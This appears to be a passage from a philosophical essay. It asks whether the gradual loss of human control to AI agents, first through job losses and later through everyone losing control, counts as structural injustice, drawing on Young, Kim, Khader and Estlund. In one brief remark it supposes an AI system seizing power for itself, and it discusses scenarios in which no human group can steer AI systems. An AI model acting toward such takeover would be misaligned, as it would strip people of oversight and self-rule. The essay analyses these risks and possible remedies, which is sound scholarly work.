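*Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theory of how capitalism survives its crises, builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's work to argue that elites may promise to share wealth when they fear a revolt, but have little reason to keep the promise once the danger has passed. The promise lasts longer if people secure it through institutions such as the vote, constitutional rights to support, and benefits that rise automatically in a recession, though people still have to keep defending it.

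*Position* (2026) argues that governments should pass a tax on AI by the token (the small unit of text that language models process) before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. This is sensible, but a later government could repeal the tax or spend the money on something else.

Something similar has happened in Alaska, which has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor, facing a large budget deficit, vetoed about half the money for it. The state's supreme court upheld the veto the following year, because residents had no right to the dividend until the legislature approved it. Alaskans still had their votes and jobs, whereas people with no jobs would have more to lose and fewer ways to object.

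In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson suggests that the state could reduce this dependence by taxing AI and giving everyone some of the money, which they would have to invest. They could spend only the returns, so they would eventually have an income that did not depend on new payments each year.

Suppose the state gives each person $10,000 a year to invest. If investments earn 5%, it takes 40 years to build a fund of $400,000, which pays $20,000 a year. If AI raises returns to 20%, a fund of $100,000 pays the same amount and takes only ten years to build. Until then, people would still need direct support from the state. A government could stop that support by leaving it out of the budget, but it would have to seize property to take the funds.

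Kulveit replies that such a scheme would make people rely more on the state. Davidson asks why that would be worse than today, when everyone's property already depends on the state. One difference is that most people today also have bargaining power because they can refuse to work, and investments would replace their wages but not that power.

A compulsory fund might also miss the fastest-growing companies. One commenter on Davidson's notes pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

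Kulveit also doubts that people would control income that others collected in their name. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, still collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how much it takes or where the money goes. Unlike the king, people with investment funds could spend the returns. But unless they could also choose who managed the funds and vote on what the companies did, they would have an income without much control.

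## The case for one theory of both stages

Sharing the income from AI would repair much of the damage of the first stage, when some people gain at others' expense, but little of the damage of the second, when everyone loses control. The two stages might therefore involve different kinds of wrong. Or one process might harm people in two ways, and the theory of structural injustice might describe both harms.

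Young's definition suits the early stage better, because it includes people whose options widen, and in the later stage nobody's do.

### How philosophers already apply the theory to AI

Philosophers have mostly used the theory to explain how AI treats some groups worse than others. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, discuss software that US hospitals used to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. Researchers found in 2019 that it selected fewer than half as many Black patients as it should have. The software predicted medical costs equally well for Black and white patients. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the software rated their needs as lower, which could happen even if none of its programmers were racist. Doctors' stereotypes, long distances to hospitals and patients' distrust may contribute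 to the gap in spending.

Inequality can also enter before anyone writes code. Lin and Chen (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* that US research on cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much funding per patient as research on sickle cell anaemia, a similarly severe disease that mostly affects Black people. Developers also need digital health records, which are easier to find in rich countries. A team that picks a problem with good funding and good data will therefore tend to build a tool for people who already get better care. Lin and Chen call AI bias a structural injustice because it adds to some people's undeserved burdens and gives others unearned benefits.

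*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) applies the theory to AI research. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI systems, and a high score brings a laboratory customers, citations and trust. Researchers therefore work on whatever the popular benchmarks measure. Rich laboratories can afford the computing power to win, and a few elite institutions create most of the influential tests. Researchers who work on less widely used languages have to compete on these tests or go largely unnoticed. Branford and Kraft think the system also harms the whole field by narrowing what counts as progress. This is close to a harm that winners and losers share, but the leading laboratories still benefit from the system.

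Browne's chapter in Browne and McKeown mentions AI only in passing, but the remark matters for the later stage. Browne argues that people can sometimes turn a structural injustice into an ordinary one by tracing its causes. For example, people who polluted the air fifty years ago did not know they were changing the climate. Once scientists traced the damage to particular activities, governments could ban or restrict them. Browne adds in a footnote that the opposite could happen if people hand tasks to neural networks whose decisions nobody can follow, because the causes of an injustice would become harder to trace.

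All these works are about harms that fall more heavily on some people than on others. No published work appears to apply the theory to universal disempowerment, so anyone making that case has to combine ideas from philosophers who were writing about housing, gender and sweatshops with the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues.

### The same actions in both stages

In the imaginary investment firm, competition for clients first causes the analysts to lose their jobs and later causes the owners to lose control. The second loss can follow the first without anyone behaving worse than before, because owners may legally cut costs, clients may legally move their money to whichever firm earns them more, and most people accept both practices.

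This applies only to the gradual route. If a general used AI to seize power, or an AI system seized it for itself, that act would cause the later loss. The theory could then explain at most why people had become too weak to prevent it.

McKeown draws on the sociologist Margaret Archer for a more detailed account of how structures change. People inherit arrangements from earlier generations that give different groups, such as landlords and tenants, different interests. They act on those interests, clash and compromise, and this produces new arrangements that often nobody wanted. The next round starts from those arrangements.

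McKeown uses this to explain the housing market, but it also fits delegation to AI. At first, every firm employs analysts, and each owner dismisses some to save money. By the next round, clients expect lower fees and few experienced analysts are left to hire. An owner who now wants people to check the agents has fewer ways to arrange it, though no owner intended this.

Structures also constrain the people they favour. A teacher with power over pupils, for example, still has to give grades that parents, universities and the school will accept. McKeown cites the sociologist Douglas Porpora, who observes that capitalists experience the pursuit of profit as a law they must obey. In her view, however, structures penalise some choices without forcing anyone to act, and powerful people can more easily bear the penalties. A landlord can charge less rent and live on a smaller income. The owners of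 the investment firm can likewise keep their analysts and earn less at first, but later they could lose the firm by making the same choice.

It would also be odd if the theory stopped applying once the last winner had lost. Suppose a hundred people own the largest firms, and 99 of them have lost effective control. The last owner still has options nobody else has, so the situation fits Young's definition. If the definition strictly requires someone to gain, the injustice ends when the last owner loses control too, even though one person is worse off and nobody is better off.

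Wolff's looser reading, which doesn't require anyone to gain, avoids this result, but it doesn't explain why a world without winners would be unjust. Someone could still call such a world a disaster that wrongs nobody, and answering that objection requires an account of the wrong that doesn't depend on anyone gaining.

### Unfreedom without anyone on top

Kim offers such an account in *Two Kinds of Structural Injustice*, starting from harm to a group that most theorists consider privileged. Men in the US are about four times as likely as women to die by suicide. Sociologists partly blame the norms that men should be self-reliant and hide their feelings, because these norms discourage men from seeking help. The same norms also favour men, since people who believe that men are less emotional may conclude that they make better leaders.

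Kim argues that structural injustice comes in two kinds. Structural unfreedom exists when social structures systematically and harmfully constrain the members of a group. Structural inequality exists when those structures place a group below others in power, in esteem or in how much its interests count. A woman who gives up her career because childcare is expensive and employers pay women less suffers both. A man who feels unable to ask for help because of a norm about how men should behave suffers structural unfreedom, but that norm does not place men below women.

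According to Kim, Young's definition wrongly implies that domination and deprivation always occur together. This is a little unfair, since Young wrote that people face domination *or* deprivation. But on a strict reading, Young did require that other people gain, and Kim's definition of unfreedom does not. Under Kim's definition, a structure can therefore be unjust to a group even if nobody is in a higher position than that group.

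Kim doesn't discuss AI, and the men in the example keep their advantages over women, so extending the argument to a structure with no winners takes a further step, though it seems a small one. If men lost their advantages but the norm still stopped them from seeking help, it would harm them just as much. The harm would also still be unjust, because its injustice never depended on their advantages.

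A bigger difficulty is that Kim writes about particular social groups, and humanity as a whole isn't one. But people could lose control in different ways depending on their position. Competition between firms would stop owners from checking their agents, rivalry between states would put similar pressure on officials, and workers would have lost the jobs that let them refuse orders. If every group suffers structural unfreedom in its own way, then everyone suffers it, even if humanity isn't a single group.

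Losing influence could harm even the rich. Kim decides what counts as harm using the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, the freedoms she considers necessary for a life of dignity. Kim relies on two of them, life and emotional health, but the list also includes control over one's environment, which covers taking part effectively in political choices. An owner with large dividends but no influence over firms or governments would lack this capability, as would an unemployed analyst.

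Kim's distinction sorts the people in this story as follows.

| Group | Structural unfreedom | Structural inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts who lose their jobs | Yes | Yes |
| Owners who still control their agents | Little | No, they stand above others |
| Owners who are rich but have lost control | Yes | No |
| Everyone, once no human group has control | Yes | Not in power, though gaps in wealth may remain |

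The last row assumes that AI systems don't have power over people. Himmelreich and Lim treat it as an open question how far AI is itself part of the structure of society. If AI systems work like a market or a legal code, they can constrain everyone without anyone having power over the rest. If they are agents with power over people, humans could suffer structural inequality as well.

The distinction also explains why sharing out income would help more with one stage than the other. Kim describes a couple, Larry and Lisa, who have a baby and can't afford childcare. Lisa gives up her career because Larry earns more. If Larry got a 50% raise, they could pay for childcare and Lisa could work, but she would still earn less than he does and be more vulnerable if they disagreed. The raise would reduce her unfreedom but not the inequality between them. Equal payments to everyone, funded by a tax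 on AI, could instead narrow the gaps between people without giving any of them more control.

Kim's theory covers both unfreedom and inequality, which makes it easier to see that the same norms often cause both, as they do for men and women. A critic could say that Kim has two theories under one name, and this is partly right, since the two complaints are different and call for different remedies. But if the pressure to cut costs first impoverishes the analysts and then removes the owners' control, it would be a mistake to study the two losses separately.

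Treating the two stages together also shows why winners might help to change a structure that favours them. Kim borrows a distinction from the sociologist Caroline New, who thinks men have a "conservative" interest in keeping an order that meets some of their needs and an "emancipatory" interest in a different order that would meet those needs better. The heads of AI firms who called for slower development in September 2026 plausibly had both interests, since they were earning a great deal from the race and feared where it would end. Kim doesn't expect emancipatory interests to be enough to move privileged people, and little that happened that autumn suggests they are.

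### Who should act

Young thought that everyone whose actions sustain a structural injustice shares a responsibility to change it, even if they are not to blame. They should act together, but they have some choice about what to do. Marin (2024) writes in *Structural Responsibility* that Young offered four guides to that choice: people's power over the process, the privilege they get from it, their interest in changing it and their collective ability, meaning the organisations through which they could act.

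Privilege matters because people who benefit can usually give something up without much hardship. Interest matters because victims tend to understand an injustice best, so Young wanted them to lead. Her example of collective ability was the American students who campaigned against sweatshops in the late 1990s and early 2000s. They had little influence as shoppers, but their universities had more, and the students persuaded several to support efforts to improve working conditions.

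Early on, a large capital owner's power and privilege both suggest a demanding responsibility. The owner can vote for directors who keep human auditors, and can afford the lower profits. The owner's interest is mixed, because delegation is profitable now but threatens the owner's control later. Small savers can do little alone, but they could press their pension fund to use its votes. Later, the owner may still be rich but unable to change what any firm does. Judged by privilege, the owner would then have a heavy responsibility but no power to carry it out. Marin warns against inferring responsibility from privilege in this way, because receiving benefits doesn't by itself make anyone better able to change a structure.

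An AI firm decides whether its customers can inspect its systems, or switch to a competitor's without losing their records. Shareholders and most governments lack this kind of power. The firm profits when customers can't leave, so its immediate interest is to keep them dependent. AI firms could set common standards, though competition law complicates this. Once AI does most of a firm's research and testing, the firm's staff may want to redesign the systems but know too little to do it.

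A state can make every competitor bear the same cost, which no firm can do, and it can negotiate treaties. Its officials gain from cheap administration and surveillance, so citizens may have the strongest interest in change. If the state later relied on AI to draft and enforce its laws, officials would have more reason to want change. They might still have full authority to change the laws, but no independent way to check whether their changes had been carried out.

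An early adopter, such as a consultant with an AI assistant, has a modest privilege and almost no power. Browne describes a similar case, in which Rosa rents a home in the suburbs of London and so plays a small part in a housing market that leaves other people homeless. Browne doesn't think Rosa is at fault if she fails to campaign about it, partly because she may play an equally small part in thousands of other injustices and can't take them all up. The consultant likewise has a good deal of choice about how to respond, and joining a professional body that sets terms for using AI might be enough. Later, the consultant would have a stronger interest in change, but a strike or boycott would achieve little if clients no longer needed consultants.

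In each case, people have more reason to want change as they lose the power to achieve it. The early winners gain the insight that Young valued in victims only when they become victims themselves, after they have lost the power to use it. Until then, the people who lost first are best placed to warn them. For example, an analyst who used to catch bad deals knows which mistakes the owners will no longer notice.

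In Young's account, people change structures by persuading one another as fellow citizens. Marin thinks Young overlooked that people can also use the particular power their position gives them, including by refusing to do what the position normally requires. The students were persuasive partly because people respected college students. The AI company employees who signed the open letter in July 2026 mostly used persuasion. An engineer who refuses to remove a safety check uses power that other citizens don't have, but will keep that power only as long as the company needs engineers.

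### When an avoidable injustice can no longer be avoided

Parts of the early stage fit McKeown's deliberate type, for example if a company lobbies against rules on automation so that it can keep its remaining workers cheap and easy to replace. More of it seems to fit her avoidable type. Branford and Kraft classify the injustice in the competition over benchmarks as avoidable because its harms are now foreseeable and the most powerful laboratories could change the system. They do so even though it looks like the pure type, since no one designed the competition and most of the people in it mean well. Delegation in 2026 is avoidable for the same reasons. Nobody planned the race, but several writers have described where it might lead, and governments and firms can still limit it.

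If nobody could limit the injustice any longer, it would move towards McKeown's pure type. She doesn't discuss cases that change type. Because people have forecast this loss, it could count as pure only if the capacity to remedy an injustice matters more than foresight. There is good reason to think it does in this case, because people who know about a danger but can do nothing about it have no more responsibility to stop it than people who know nothing.

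The change would probably be gradual. In the earlier example, the cost of running the investment firm for a week without its agents rises from 2% to 40% of a year's profit over ten years. If the rise is steady, the cost grows by about 35% a year. If losing more than 10% would ruin the firm, the owners can afford such a week for a little over five years. After that, they would need a rule that made all their competitors go without agents for the week too. If the regulators also came to depend on AI agents, they might no longer be able to enforce such a rule.

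An injustice that nobody can remedy any more may have been avoidable, or even deliberate, a few years earlier, and the people who could have remedied it then are still answerable for what they did. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but could have stayed sober. In the same way, owners who watched the cost rise for five years can't excuse themselves in the sixth by saying they have no choice. Regulators who had longer to act have even less of an excuse.

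Early winners therefore have a responsibility to preserve their ability to change course. This could cost much less than refusing to delegate. The investment firm could keep a few analysts to manage one fund without AI, and store its records in a form that another developer's system could use. It could also run without its agents for one week every year, so that the owners would notice if working without them was becoming unaffordable. A government could require the same precautions of every large bank, so that careful banks didn't lose clients to less careful ones.

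McKeown thinks only wholesale social change could end a pure structural injustice. In the case of climate change, everyone acting together could still bring that about. People who had lost control to AI might be in a similar position, where no group could turn the systems off alone, but all of them together could. They would then still share a responsibility to organise. Marin argues that people should not be responsible for changing structures they can't change, so if even all of humanity could not turn the systems off, nobody would have that responsibility. Kim's account could still explain why their situation was unjust, but it would be too late for anyone to have a duty to end it.

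## The case for two theories

Kim can apply one theory to both stages because structural unfreedom can exist without winners. Someone who thinks winners are essential can agree that the same competition takes away the analysts' jobs and the owners' control, and still hold that these are two different wrongs. Other people gained when the analysts lost their jobs, but nobody gains when no human group has control any more.

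### Why it matters that someone gains

The second clause of Young's definition, read strictly, requires somebody to gain. Estlund (2020) reads it this way in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, so that domination or deprivation counts as structural injustice only where there is also inequality. Universal disempowerment may bring severe deprivation, but it leaves no inequality of power between people.

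Some inequality of wealth might remain. An owner who has lost control of the investment firm may still live far better than a former analyst, and that difference could satisfy Young's second clause. But it is left over from the early stage, and removing it would not give anyone control.

Wolff would read the clause more loosely, but Khader's *Why is Oppression Wrong?* gives a reason not to. Khader treats oppression as one part of structural injustice and asks whether oppression is wrong because it makes people less free. The philosopher Marilyn Frye had compared an oppressed person to a bird in a cage, where any one bar looks harmless but together the bars keep the bird in.

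Khader objects that social structures limit everyone's options. A girl who spends family holidays helping in the kitchen is more likely to end up doing housework and care work than a boy who spends them watching sport. Both lose options they never had a chance to consider, and so does a child who learns the piano instead of the flute. If losing options were what made oppression wrong, all three children would be victims, and nobody could tell the people who lose from the people who benefit. Khader concludes that oppression is wrong because it subordinates people, so that they get less and count for less because of their group.

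The early stage of delegation can fit this description. Graduates who can't find a first job lose bargaining power to the firms that no longer need them. In the later stage, no group of people has power over the rest, so nobody is subordinate to anyone else in that sense.

Khader's argument shows only that the later stage would not be oppression, so that stage could still be unjust in another way. Khader accepts that some structural injustices, such as climate change, may not be oppression, and that bad institutions can wrong people when better ones were feasible. Kim objects that Khader overlooks unfreedom as an injustice in its own right.

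The example of the children also shows that two outcomes can share a cause and still differ morally. Children get used to what they see and do, and this produces both a harmless preference for the piano and an unfair division of housework. Similarly, competition may drive both stages of delegation. If so, governments would know where to intervene, but they would still need to work out what kind of wrong each stage involves.

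### A mine without fans

Suppose 60 people work in a coal mine, and its four owners run it from an office at the top of the shaft. Good ventilation would cost $300,000 a year and clear away both the dust that damages the miners' lungs and the methane that can explode. The owners go without it for ten years and save $3 million, and 20 miners fall ill. Then the methane explodes, killing all four owners and 30 of the miners.

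The lack of ventilation caused both the illness and the explosion. But the owners made money from the decision that made the miners ill, and nobody made money from the explosion.

While the owners were still alive under the rubble, rescuers owed them the same help as anyone else. Their families deserve sympathy. But nobody owes the owners compensation, because they chose to take the risk and could have ended it at any time. An owner who voted for fans every year and was outvoted three to one would have a better claim, but only against the other three. That owner would still have kept a quarter of the savings.

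The miners still have a complaint after the explosion. The $3 million is now part of the owners' estates, and the sick miners and the families of the dead can claim it. The owners would have been better off buying the fans, but their loss doesn't compensate the miners. Similarly, a thief who crashes a stolen car still owes the victim for it, even if the crash leaves him worse off than before the theft.

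The explosion was a disaster for everyone it killed. It was also an injustice to the miners, because other people had risked the miners' lives to save money. Hardly anyone would doubt this if only miners had died, and the four deaths in the office don't make it any less unjust. The three owners who had voted against the fans also died, but the explosion was not an injustice to them.

Wolff, in Browne and McKeown, recalls the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh. Deep cracks had appeared the day before, and garment workers begged their managers not to send them in. The managers insisted, and the collapse killed 1,134 people. If every manager had died too, the workers' families would have had just as much to complain about.

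Similarly, an analyst who loses a job and then all influence as a citizen has two complaints. The owners of the investment firm share only the second, and they helped cause the loss of influence.

The mine owners could have bought fans, so they are easier to blame than the owners of the investment firm. Suppose instead that no mine in the district has fans, and that any mine that raised its prices to pay for them would lose its customers and close. The illness now looks like structural injustice in Young's sense, since the miners suffer, the owners profit and no owner can fix the problem alone. The explosion still benefits nobody, and it is also harder to say whose fault it is.

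### Injustice with nobody at fault

Estlund asks how something can be wrong if nobody did anything wrong, which he calls the culprit problem. He thinks a wrong should give people grounds for resentment or indignation, but nobody has grounds to resent a hurricane.

Estlund tests Young's theory by imagining a town called Plainville, where the police deter most muggings until a hurricane leaves the town without a working police force for several years. Stronger residents can now rob weaker ones and get away with it. On the philosopher Philip Pettit's influential theory, having this power amounts to domination even if they never use it. But the hurricane created the situation, so the weaker residents have nobody to resent for it. Estlund concludes that no pattern of power or wealth is a wrong in itself. If a pattern is a wrong, that must be partly because of how it came about.

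The same test applies to universal disempowerment. If a disease left every adult unable to follow a complicated argument, AI systems would have to run everything. No human group could steer society, but nobody would have wronged anybody. So if it is unjust for people to lose control through competition, the injustice must lie in something people did.

Even if everyone has a duty to restore human control, that doesn't make losing it unjust, just as a duty to help the victims of a hurricane doesn't make the hurricane unjust.

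Estlund thinks Young gave up on blame too early, because people can also be at fault for what they neglect to do, and for harm that comes much later. If a builder uses poor materials and the building collapses decades later, the builder has wronged the people inside, even if he is long dead. Similarly, if AI firms and governments ignore good warnings in the 2020s, people who find in 2060 that nobody can control AI will have a complaint of negligence against them, whether or not anyone gained.

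Collins's *Rage Against the Machine* replies to a later version of Estlund's paper and defends the idea of structural wrongs without culprits. Collins argues that a social structure, unlike a hurricane, consists of people in particular positions whose actions keep it going. People can therefore reasonably resent the structure even if nobody in it is to blame, and their anger can still persuade those who hold the positions to act differently. Collins compares this to a head of state who apologises for something the state did centuries ago without admitting personal guilt.

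This is a good defence of the analysts' anger. They can resent an industry that treats them as disposable, and fund managers, clients and regulators may listen. The defence works less well for the later stage, which Collins doesn't discuss. If AI systems held most of the positions and made most of the choices, resenting the structure would make less sense, because people would no longer be keeping it going and those who heard the complaint could do little about it.

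Collins also quotes a definition by the philosopher Sally Haslanger that doesn't mention winners. Under it, a structure is unjust if it distorts people's understanding of what is valuable, or organises them in ways that are unjust, harmful or wrong. Universal disempowerment could easily fit. But the definition is so broad that anyone using it would still have to explain what was wrong with a structure that disempowers everyone.

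In *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?*, the summary of a talk, Estlund (2025) suggests that structures without culprits only seem wrong. Unequal structures often look like the work of someone who favoured one group, so people ask who benefits, as if looking for a culprit. He compares the impression of wrong to feeling in danger on a ledge you know is safe. In the later stage, no human benefits, so even that impression might fade.

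This would separate the two stages sharply, but it would also undermine the analysts' complaint. If Estlund is right, their loss is not a wrong either, unless somebody was at fault. Anyone who wants to keep that complaint but treat the later loss differently should rely on Khader's argument instead.

### What else the later loss could be

If the later loss isn't structural injustice, it could be a collective action failure, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. Wolff's example is people causing pollution by burning fallen wood they collect in a forest, with no coal company profiting.

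Suppose a village has 100 households. A fire gives the household that lights it $5 worth of warmth a night, and its smoke does 10 cents' worth of damage to every household, including the one that lit it. Lighting a fire therefore leaves a household $4.90 better off, whatever the others do. But if all 100 households light one, each gets $5 of warmth and $10 of damage, so each is $5 worse off than if nobody had lit a fire.

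This explains how sensible people could give up control that all of them wanted to keep, even if no one acted maliciously or came out ahead. It doesn't explain why the result would be unjust. Wolff himself thinks such cases may be harmful and still worth fixing without being unjust. The explanation also leaves out people born later, who never had a choice about the fires.

A second possibility is that humanity would lose its future. Bales connects the loss of human influence to existential risk, which the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have written about. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes events that would "permanently and drastically destroy" the potential for desirable development. This view explains why losing control forever would be so much worse than losing it for ten years, and why the loss would matter to people who don't exist yet. Young's definition doesn't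 distinguish a temporary injustice from a permanent one.

However, this account is about how well the future goes, not who decides. If AI systems ran the world very well and nobody could change what they did, humanity might have lost nothing that matters under this account. It also implies that the former analyst and the former owner would have the same complaint, although only one of them helped cause the loss.

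The later stage could also be a loss of collective self-rule, meaning people's ability to decide together how their society develops. This is close to what Bales calls disenfranchisement. Such a loss could give people grounds for complaint even if they were rich, equal and well looked after. Khader separates it from oppression, because many oppressed people suffer harms that have nothing to do with who governs them. In the later stage, everyone could lose self-rule without anyone being subordinate to anyone else.

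The philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice shows how a society could have economic equality without self-rule. *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel, 2022) applies the theory to AI systems that help decide who gets parole, loans or welfare. One of Rawls's principles allows economic inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off people most. Equal payments to everyone would satisfy that principle. But Rawls also thought that citizens must be able to know and accept the grounds on which their institutions work. A society in which nobody could follow the reasons for AI decisions would fail this requirement even if everyone had the same income.

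The difficulty with self-rule is that many people have never had much of it. Bales points out that a cruel dictator losing control differs from a democracy losing it. The dictator had no right to that power. The dictator's subjects had little influence to lose, though they would also lose the chance to overthrow the government and rule themselves. Similarly, the owners of the investment firm can complain about losing their say as citizens, but not about losing power over others that they should never have had.

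Three imaginary cases show where the accounts disagree. In each case, all people lose control together and none of them gains from it.

| Does the account find something wrong? | AI runs the world well forever | People regain control after 50 years | Everyone alive freely votes to give up control for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural injustice, read strictly | No | No | No |
| Collective action failure | Only if people wanted to keep control | Only if people wanted to keep control | No |
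| Loss of humanity's future | Probably not | No, unless the damage lasts | Only if the future goes badly |
| Loss of collective self-rule | Yes | Yes, for those 50 years | Not for the voters, but perhaps for their descendants |

Loss of self-rule fits universal disempowerment best because it concerns the loss of control itself. The other two accounts are still useful. A collective action failure could explain how people lost their self-rule, and the loss of a good future would make that loss much worse.

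### Old debts and people not yet born

The early winners may still owe the early losers something after both have lost control, as the miners' claim on the owners' money shows. An owner who has lost control of the investment firm may still have the money saved by dismissing the analysts, and a court that still worked could make the owner share it. But paying this debt would not restore anyone's control, so the debt doesn't make the later loss the same wrong as the earlier one.

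The winners' duties might also change when they lose power. Kapelner (2021), in *Structural Injustice and the Duties of the Privileged*, argues that privileged people have heavier duties to fight structural injustice because they pose a constant threat of domination. On that view, an owner who could no longer dominate anybody would lose the extra duty, though not necessarily the debt. This supports treating the two stages separately, since an owner's duties could change while their wealth stayed the same.

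A stronger reply concerns future generations. People born after the loss would never have shared in the gains from delegation, while some people in earlier generations would have grown rich on them. There would then be winners and losers after all, living at different times. Young's phrase "at the same time" seems to rule this out, though she may only have meant that one process has both effects.

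This reply is partly right. People born into a world that nobody can steer could fairly say that earlier people enjoyed the benefits and left them the harms. But they could say the same if the earlier generation had shared its gains equally, and the winners' own great-grandchildren could say it too. Their complaint would be against a whole generation, while a former analyst's is against the people who gained from the analyst's dismissal.

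AI systems might also count as the winners. If they had interests of their own and illegitimate power over people, the later stage would be a kind of domination after all.

### One explanation and two judgements

A middle view is also possible, which explains both stages in the same way but judges them separately. Wolff's account of structural injustice shows how this could work. He thinks such injustice requires a social structure, something that keeps the structure in place, serious harm or the risk of it, and a reason to call that harm unjust. In both stages of delegation, the structure could be a market or a rivalry between states, and competition could keep it in place. But the harms differ, and so do the reasons for calling them unjust. Some people gain power and wealth at others' expense in the early stage, while in the later stage people lose the ability to govern themselves.

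Estlund's paper supports this division. He suggests that thinking about structures may be valuable mainly because it shows what people need to change, even if there is no special structural kind of wrong. In the mine, ventilation would have prevented both the illness and the explosion, and the miners could have campaigned for it without deciding whether the two harms were the same injustice. But they would need to decide that before they could work out, afterwards, who owed what to whom.

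The middle view also avoids treating the people who benefit from a structure and the people who lose by it as victims in the same way, which Khader warns against. An owner who has lost control could join the analysts in demanding control back, but their shared loss wouldn't cancel what the analysts are still owed.

One problem with the middle view is that nobody has a common scale for the two wrongs. Suppose a government has $1 billion to spend. It could pay $10,000 each to 100,000 people who have lost their jobs to AI, or hire 5,000 inspectors at $200,000 each to keep AI systems under human control. Someone concerned about inequality would favour the payments, and someone concerned about self-rule would favour the inspectors. The middle view gives the government no way to choose between them. Kim's theory has much the same problem, because it also treats unfreedom and inequality as separate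 concerns.

The boundary between the stages would also be unclear. If 40 of the 100 largest owners had lost control of their firms, they would have less power than the other 60 but might still be far richer than any analyst. *Oppression, Domination, and the Structure of Graded Inequality* (Hominh, 2024) rejects theories that pair every oppressed group with an oppressor group, and proposes a model with many levels. Such a model would suit this period better than a simple division into winners and losers. But both judgements would then apply to many of the same people at once, and anyone using the model would have to avoid counting the same loss twice.

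Finally, the middle view may leave some victims with nobody to blame. In the published version of his paper, which Collins quotes, Estlund suggests that people might resent the actual culprits, living or dead, and accept that they have no grounds to resent the rest of a bad situation. He admits that this leaves the idea of structural injustice "rough and disunified". An analyst can at least identify the people who profited from the dismissals. Someone born long after the loss of control might find a few negligent officials and executives in the historical record, and many people who only did what their competitors were doing.
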